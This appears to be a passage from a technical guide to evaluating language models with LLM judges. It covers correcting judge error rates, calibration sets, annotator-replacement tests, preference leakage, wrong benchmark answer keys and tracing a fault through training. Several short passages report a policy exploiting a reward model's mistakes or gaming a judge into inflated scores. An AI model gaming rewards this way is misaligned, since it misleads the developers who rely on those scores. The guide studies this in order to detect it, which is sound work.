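Suppose people pass 54% of the calibration responses. The judge passes 63% of them but only 60% of the test set, which suggests the calibration responses are slightly better than the test set as a whole. With λ = 0.52, the best value for this judge, the estimate falls from 54% to 52.4%. Setting λ to 0 would ignore the judge, and setting it to 1 would give the plain method. The developer estimates λ from the data, and it is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's.

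*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 1,000 test responses and 200 randomly chosen human labels, with a true rate of 50%.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 |
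|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 37.3 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 9.3 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

With the example judge, the tuned method makes 200 human labels as informative as about 290 labels used alone. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large random samples, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than even the plain method unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that no standard method beats the tuned method for pass-or-fail verdicts.

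These results assume plenty of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than using human labels alone when there are very few labels. The software it describes doesn't report judge statistics when there are fewer than 15 labelled items.

Even 50 human labels may be too few to correct a weak judge's scores usefully. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, with human labels for a random tenth of them. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the judge's raw score never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. But the 41 to 49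 human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges probably added nothing.

### When the calibration set differs from the test set

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction over prediction-powered inference is that its calibration set doesn't need the same share of good responses as the test set. It assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The plain prediction-powered method assumes that the average difference between the judge's scores and people's is the same in both, but that difference usually changes with the share of good responses. The tuned prediction-powered method and human labels alone both need calibration responses that are representative of the test set.

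The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. The true rate on the test set is 50% in both rows, and the judge has the same sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) on the calibration set as before.

| What differs | Human labels alone | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the calibration responses are good | 30% | 42% | 35% | 50% |
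| The judge's specificity falls to 0.5 on the test set | 50% | 60% | 55% | 67% |

The top row might describe a calibration set made from an older, weaker model's responses. Rogan-Gladen is the only method that gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend the method for this reason.

The bottom row might describe a new model that writes more persuasive wrong answers. The judge's pass rate rises to 70%, and Rogan-Gladen is the least accurate because dividing by 0.6 turns the unexpected 10 points into almost 17. This kind of change is a serious possibility whenever a policy has trained against the judge.

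Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This helps if we know which feature affects the judge and each group has enough labels. Labelling a fresh random sample from the test set itself is safer. Rogan-Gladen then loses its main advantage, and the tuned method is the better choice.

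### Comparing two systems

A comparison between models is less reliable than a single score because the judge's error rates can differ between them. In the example where specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.5, suppose the calibration set came from model A and the test responses from model B. If half of each model's responses are good, the correction gives 50% for A and 67% for B, so B appears to lead by 17 points even though the models are equally good.

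*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such an error on real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's lead, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
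|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, separate sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its intervals clearly excluded zero. With separate human-labelled sets, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were around 100 points wide. Only the tuned prediction-powered method correctly identified the better model, though it overestimated that model's lead.

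Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so halving J roughly doubles the margin of error. The example judge has a J of 0.6. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, a clear warning that the corrected score for Gemma would be imprecise.

A comparison can be wrong even when the judge's J doesn't differ clearly between the models. In mathematics, neither judge's J did, and the models were nearly tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when they look bad instead of searching for a method that gives a better answer.

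Correction can also introduce errors into a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. They split the data at random 100 times, each time using a tenth of the votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores reproduced it in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the small calibration set added noise. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected scores reproduced the ranking in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%.

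If a judge had the same error rates for every model, its raw scores would rank the models correctly, apart from chance errors. Gemini 3 Flash consistently failed to rank them correctly, which suggests that its error rates differed between models. A developer who only needs to know which model is better can use raw scores if the error rates are similar, but has to check that with human labels for each model.

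### Drawing the calibration set

The simplest reliable design is to have people grade a random sample of the responses under test without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer shouldn't reuse human grades already used to choose the judge's prompt.

Developers distort the error rates if they favour the responses that look most informative, such as those the judge failed, when choosing which to label. Suppose the example judge grades 1,000 responses, half of them good. It fails 50 good ones and 350 bad ones. If people check all 400 failed responses but only 100 of the 600 passed ones, the sample will have 125 good responses, of which the judge passed 75. Its sensitivity then appears to be 60% instead of 90%. The developer can fix this by weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents, which is one for a failed response and six for a passed one.

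When a developer has a stock of labelled responses and uses Rogan-Gladen, the mix of good and bad ones matters too. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about 10 of each, followed by this split:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

Suppose only 10% of the test responses are good, so the example judge passes 36% of the test set. For a calibration set of 200, the formula gives 151 bad and 49 good responses. This split has a margin of error of 12 points, compared with 14 for an even split. If half the test responses are good, using the formula barely reduces the margin of error.

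### Choosing its size

For the tuned prediction-powered method, the number of labels depends mainly on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge can grade as many responses as needed, a margin of error of w requires about

m = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − r²) / w²

Estimating a true rate of 50% with a margin of error of 5 points takes 384 human labels without a judge. Using the example judge, which has an r² of 0.375, reduces this to 240. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 reduces it to 138, but one with 0.6 for both only reduces it to 369. A pilot of 50 to 100 human labels gives a rough estimate of r², and so a rough idea of whether the judge is worth using.

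On subjective work, using a judge can save very few human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with people's ratings of AI-written work in their own occupations. Even after adjustment, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which could narrow the margin of error by at most about 4%. In the paper's tests, prediction-powered estimates were hardly more precise than estimates from human labels alone.

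Lyu and Thompson also cite a proof that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This is discouraging for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

### Renewing it

What has changed determines whether a developer needs new human labels.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge, or new instructions for the judge | Run it on the labelled responses again; the human labels are still valid |
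| New version of the model under test | Label a random sample of its responses |
| New kinds of prompts or users | Label a random sample of the new responses |
| New grading guidelines | Relabel the old responses |

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that a chosen judge can be out of date within months, so it is valuable to keep labelled responses for testing its successor. Comparing the new judge with the old one isn't enough, because judges that agree can share the same bias.

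Reusing the judge's old error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction for a new version of the tested model requires a large sample to check that they haven't changed. With 100 bad responses from each version, the margin of error on the difference in specificity is about 13 points, so a 10-point fall could easily go unnoticed. For the example judge, that fall would raise the corrected rate by 8 points.

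### The right order on the wrong scale

Developers often choose the judge that best agrees with people about which of two responses is better. Lyu and Thompson found that this agreement is little help in telling whether the judge's pass rate is right. The people in their data had rated responses from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. If someone rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both put the summaries in the same order, but the person accepts three and the judge accepts none.

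All 33 judge set-ups ranked responses better than chance. People found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Each response had only one human rating, so some disagreement about individual responses is noise, but noise can't easily explain such large differences in the overall percentages.

A judge can match people's average rating and still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's average rating was only 0.12 points above people's, but it accepted 78.4% of responses because many of its ratings were just above the cut-off. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted each judge to match people's average ratings and then applied the cut-off, the acceptance rate was still typically wrong by about 11 percentage points. When they instead adjusted directly for the probability of acceptance, the error fell to 0.1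 percentage points or less.

A constant prediction, made without a judge, had a similarly small error because the human labels already contained the overall acceptance rate. A small error after correction therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge is useful. To show that, a developer has to compare the corrected estimate's precision with that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues' correction extends to estimating the share of responses at each grade, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to responses of each true grade. They simulated 1,000 conference papers with six possible grades and a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge graded 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. Every grade needs enough calibration examples, so rare grades may need to be merged.

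### Responses with no single right label

These corrections assume that each item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one answer is reasonable, for example when a remark is toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another. If a form allows only "yes" or "no", people have to pick one, and in such cases they may choose differently from the judge.

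Suppose 40 of 100 responses are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 could be either. People and the judge agree on which responses belong to each group. When forced to choose, people call 16 of the ambiguous ones toxic, and the judge calls 4 of them toxic. People then report 56% toxic and the judge 44%. A correction would raise the judge's figure to 56%, but 16 of those percentage points depend on how people choose when unsure. It would be more informative to report that 40% are clearly toxic and another 20% arguably so.

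Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question collects the same information if people are told to choose it whenever they consider both answers reasonable. The developer then has to decide what share of people must consider a response toxic for it to count as toxic, which is a policy choice that can't be settled with statistics.

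The rating format can change which judge looks best. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. A judge chosen for its agreement with people's forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen using all the answers people considered reasonable.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

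Where people disagree, a developer can ask whether the judge agrees with them as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators. If they match equally well, count the item for both.
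3. Test whether the judge's share of these wins is significantly higher than the annotator's, after subtracting an allowance from the annotator's share because human labels cost more.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed.

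The test requires the same annotators to label all the items, but this is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.50, the alpha of the mixed labels must be above 0.45 by a statistically significant margin.

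About 100 items are often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is little evidence that a judge will pass on another. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgement to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately if the judge has to represent all of them.

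A judge that passes either test may still need its scores corrected. When half the responses are good, the example judge rates 80% of all responses correctly. It agrees with other annotators exactly as often as a person who is right 80% of the time but makes both kinds of mistake equally often. That person would mark 50% of the responses as good, while the judge marks 60% as good.

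## Finding the stage where an error came in

A corrected score may show that a model is worse than its judge's scores indicated, but it doesn't show why. The cause can be hard to find because errors carry over between stages that share people, guidelines, prompts or models. If annotators who like confident answers make the training comparisons and also grade the finished model, they will give it high grades for the confidence it learned from their comparisons. New annotators with the same guidelines may do the same. If the test contains near-copies of training prompts, a model that memorised the answers will look well informed.

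A single LLM judge can link even more stages, because developers may use it to clean the comparisons, supply the reward and grade the result. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and every confident wrong one, and rejects only wrong answers that express doubt. The table shows invented results for 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hesitant | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
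| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% |
| After training | 60 | 35 | 5 | 95% |

The score rises by 25 points although the model is no more accurate.

Published experiments often have some overlap of this kind. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o both to clean labels and to judge the resulting models. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) scored its training pairs and its reported results with the same small model, and acknowledges the risk of circular evaluation. Zhang and colleagues graded their trained policies with a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, but it had also voted on the reference verdicts used to test the judges. Overlap doesn't prove that a result is wrong. In Yeh and Li's tests, GPT-4o never gave first place to the models trained on data it had cleaned.

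### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can favour a model trained on the judge's own writing, an effect called preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two smaller pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The original three models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

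The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers. Suppose two students each win 62% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than 50%, so the score is 24%. The table gives the scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
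|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so leakage isn't inevitable. Leakage also depends on what the student learns from. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between responses for DPO. So a developer who wants to keep a model as a judge should be more wary of training on its demonstrations than on its comparisons.

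The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a small trained classifier identified which student wrote a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test with human labels, instructing the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it shows that judges favour their own students more than other judges do, but not which judge is closer to the truth.

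LLM judges can favour their own model family even when they haven't supplied any training data. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from other models in those families. To measure favouritism, a family's win rate under its own judge should be compared with its win rate under the other judges, since its responses may simply be better. With a tie counted as half a win, Qwen's responses won 62% of the time under the Qwen judge and 54% under the others, so only about 8 points can be favouritism. Comparing Qwen's 62% with the other families' average of 46% under the Qwen judge would have suggested 16 points. The same kind of comparison would make the Yi judge look impartial, because it gave its own family's responses 50% and the others 50%, but the other judges gave Yi's responses only 42%.

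With the better measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's responses by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues took blind human verdicts into account. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' responses. This familiarity statistically accounted for 61% of the effect.

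Other studies found less cause for concern. DeShong and colleagues found that no judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data, though no dental expert had graded the coaching responses they used. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that a better prompt raised an agent's score by 0.069 with a judge from the agent's own model family and by 0.129 with an outside judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), two judges not used in training ranked three versions of a model in the expected order of quality in all eight tests.

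Re-scoring with an outside judge is a cheap and useful check. It can't replace human verdicts, because a policy that has learned to get inflated scores from one judge may also get them from others.

### Wrong answer keys

Grading against an answer key avoids relying on a judge's tastes, but the key may be wrong. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a clinical note. Its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and used software to calculate the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without seeing the original. They accepted a new answer if at least four attempts agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible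 to calculate from the note.

Physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed questions, mostly without seeing the original or new answers. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the originals 20%. These rates apply only to the disputed questions.

The original answer key made leading models seem 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. Ye and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with rewards based on the original answers and on the new ones, and the model trained on the original answers scored 13.5 points lower on questions that physicians had answered.

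Some errors were in the software that did the calculations. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found and fixed more than 20, including wrong formulas. Running the same software again would reproduce these errors instead of detecting them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests where the program that generates the reference answers and the program that checks them share mistakes.

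Audits of other benchmarks have found similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. *SALUS* (2026) covers BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. OpenAI reported two audits of programming tasks in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

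| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | 25% needed a corrected question or answer; another 28% remained uncertain |
| BIRD | 200 random tasks | 34% had errors |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with closer review of 286 that software flagged | 27% broken according to AI agents and a researcher, 34% according to engineers |
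| SWE-bench Verified | The 27.6% of tasks that models often failed | At least 59% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions |

How auditors choose items affects the error rate they find. The 59% for SWE-bench Verified comes only from tasks that models often failed, and by itself implies that at least 16% of the whole set is faulty. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a set of questions about long documents, acknowledges that an audit of failed questions leaves the overall error rate unknown. Such an audit can also miss wrong answer keys that models happen to match. *Jais 3* (2026) notes that its own audit couldn't detect faults in questions that all the selected models answered correctly. A random sample like the one from BIRD avoids both problems. In the BIRD sample, 47 of the 68 faulty tasks were still unchanged after the benchmark's maintainers released an update.

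Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* takes its figure from an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Such figures differ partly because some audits flag a question as soon as one reviewer objects.

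Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised seven models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 points but didn't change their ranking. It also made the models look less overconfident, because a model that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

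Faulty tests can also raise scores. The best model passed 80.3% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, although about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if it passed every sound task, at least 10 points of its score must have come from broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but has since withdrawn the recommendation.

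### Tracing a fault through training

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually clear account of tracing a fault to its source. It reports that OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users got.

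OpenAI then compared responses to the same training task with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. As training continued, creatures became more common by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy setting. The fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, also contained many creatures. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common and developers then reuse the model's responses as demonstrations. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

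False medical claims are harder to find than the word "goblin" because finding them takes experts, but the general approach is the same. Suppose a model gives confident wrong answers to medical questions. After checking the answer key, its developer can run four tests.

| Test | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Search the demonstrations | They contain the same false claims, and the fault is already present after fine-tuning | Demonstrations |
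| Have fresh annotators relabel comparisons without seeing the original choices | They differ from the original annotators mainly on medical pairs, and in one direction | Comparisons or their guidelines |
| Compare rewards with human verdicts at successive checkpoints | Rewards rise while physicians' approval falls, and the original annotators dislike the later answers too | Reward model |
| Measure the judge's errors on medical answers | It accepts many more bad answers than on other subjects | Evaluation, and any training stage that used the judge |

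If the fault appears during fine-tuning but the demonstrations are accurate, the likely cause is that they contain facts the pretrained model didn't know.

### A worked case

In this invented example, a model answers 400 medical questions, and the answer key marks 100 of its confident answers as wrong. Physicians answer those 100 questions and a random 60 of the others without seeing the key. They find that the key is wrong on 20 of the 100 and none of the 60. That leaves 80 confident errors, or 20% of the answers. The developer tests earlier checkpoints on the corrected questions and finds that the rate of confident errors was 8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so most of the problem appeared during preference tuning.

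A physician reads 200 random medical demonstrations and finds confident false claims in six. A search of the full set, by meaning as well as wording, finds only four of the model's 80 wrong answers there. The demonstrations need correcting, but they can't explain most of the wrong answers.

Two physicians from outside the original pool separately relabel 300 randomly chosen medical comparisons, and a third settles their disagreements. In a study by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level researchers averaged 10.4 minutes per difficult pair. At that speed, the first two physicians would need 104 hours in total. The third should also review some pairs on which the others agreed, because *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual medical annotators often miss factual errors that a later reviewer confirms.

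The original labels differ from the physicians' final choices on 99 medical pairs, or 33%, while the first two physicians disagree with each other on only 15%. On non-medical pairs, the rates are 18% and 16%. The medical labels are therefore unusually poor, and the difficulty of the choices doesn't fully explain why. In 69 of the 99 pairs, the original annotator had chosen the more confident response. The physicians preferred the less confident response in 55% of all pairs, so if the mistakes were random, the annotator would have chosen the more confident one in only about 54 of the 99.

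**Rewards.** The developer has physicians grade the answers from four checkpoints, without telling them which checkpoint each answer came from.

| Point in preference tuning | Average reward | Judge's pass rate | Physicians' pass rate | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 81% | 70% | 8% |
| One third | 0.6 | 85% | 73% | 10% |
| Two thirds | 1.1 | 87% | 72% | 15% |
| End | 1.5 | 88% | 68% | 20% |

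After the first third, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Either the reward model learned a bias from its labels, or the policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. To find out which, the developer asks the original annotators to compare answers from the second and last rows. The annotators prefer the final model's answers 64% of the time, while physicians prefer them only 41% of the time. The reward model has therefore learned what the annotators like, and the main problem is in the labels.

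**Judge.** The physicians reject 128 of the final model's 400 answers, and the judge accepts 88 of those, or 69%. On other subjects, it accepts only 20% of bad answers. This explains why the developer didn't notice the fault sooner. Grading the finished model couldn't have caused the fault, but the developer had also used the judge to clean the comparisons, which could have.

The annotators' raw votes already favored confident responses, and the judge strengthened that bias when it cleaned the data. Annotators chose the more confident response in 580 of 1,000 medical comparisons. The judge then removed 150 comparisons, including 130 in which annotators had chosen the less confident response. That left 560 confident choices out of 850, so their share rose from 58% to 66%.

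To confirm the diagnosis, the developer repeats preference tuning with one change at a time. Restoring the comparisons the judge removed lowers the rate of confident errors from 20% to 17%, but with 400 questions that difference could be due to chance. Using physicians' labels for all the medical comparisons lowers the rate to 10%, close to the starting rate of 8%.

### What to keep apart and what to store

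This diagnosis was possible because the physicians had taken no part in the training. Developers can reserve some annotators for evaluation, preferably from another vendor. Someone who did not write the training guidelines can write the instructions for these annotators. Developers also need held-out prompts with no near-copies in the training data.

At least one judge should come from a model family that hasn't been used to write demonstrations, clean labels or supply rewards. *CoEval* (2026) automatically excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. That model may still have learned from another vendor's responses, so developers also need to record where their training data came from. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) similarly separates the judge that supervises training from the one that evaluates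 the result. Developers also shouldn't use the judge or annotators reserved for evaluation to choose between checkpoints, since the chosen checkpoint may simply be the one that best fits those evaluators' preferences.

Developers should store each label with the annotator's number, the time, the raw vote, the guideline version and the model that wrote each response. When they clean a dataset, they should also record what they removed or changed, which judge and prompt they used, and the reason for each change. The reasons are easy to lose. For thirteen of its corrections, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* records the change but not the reason.

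In the worked case, the bias probably began with version 3 of the guidelines. Annotators made 400 of the medical comparisons under version 2 and chose the more confident response 46% of the time. Version 3 added an instruction to prefer direct answers, and in the next 600 comparisons annotators chose the more confident response 66% of the time. The prompts or the models may have changed at the same time, so the developer gives some of the version 2 comparisons to new annotators, half using version 2 and half using version 3. If those using version 3 choose confident answers more often, the developer needs to rewrite the instruction before buying more labels.
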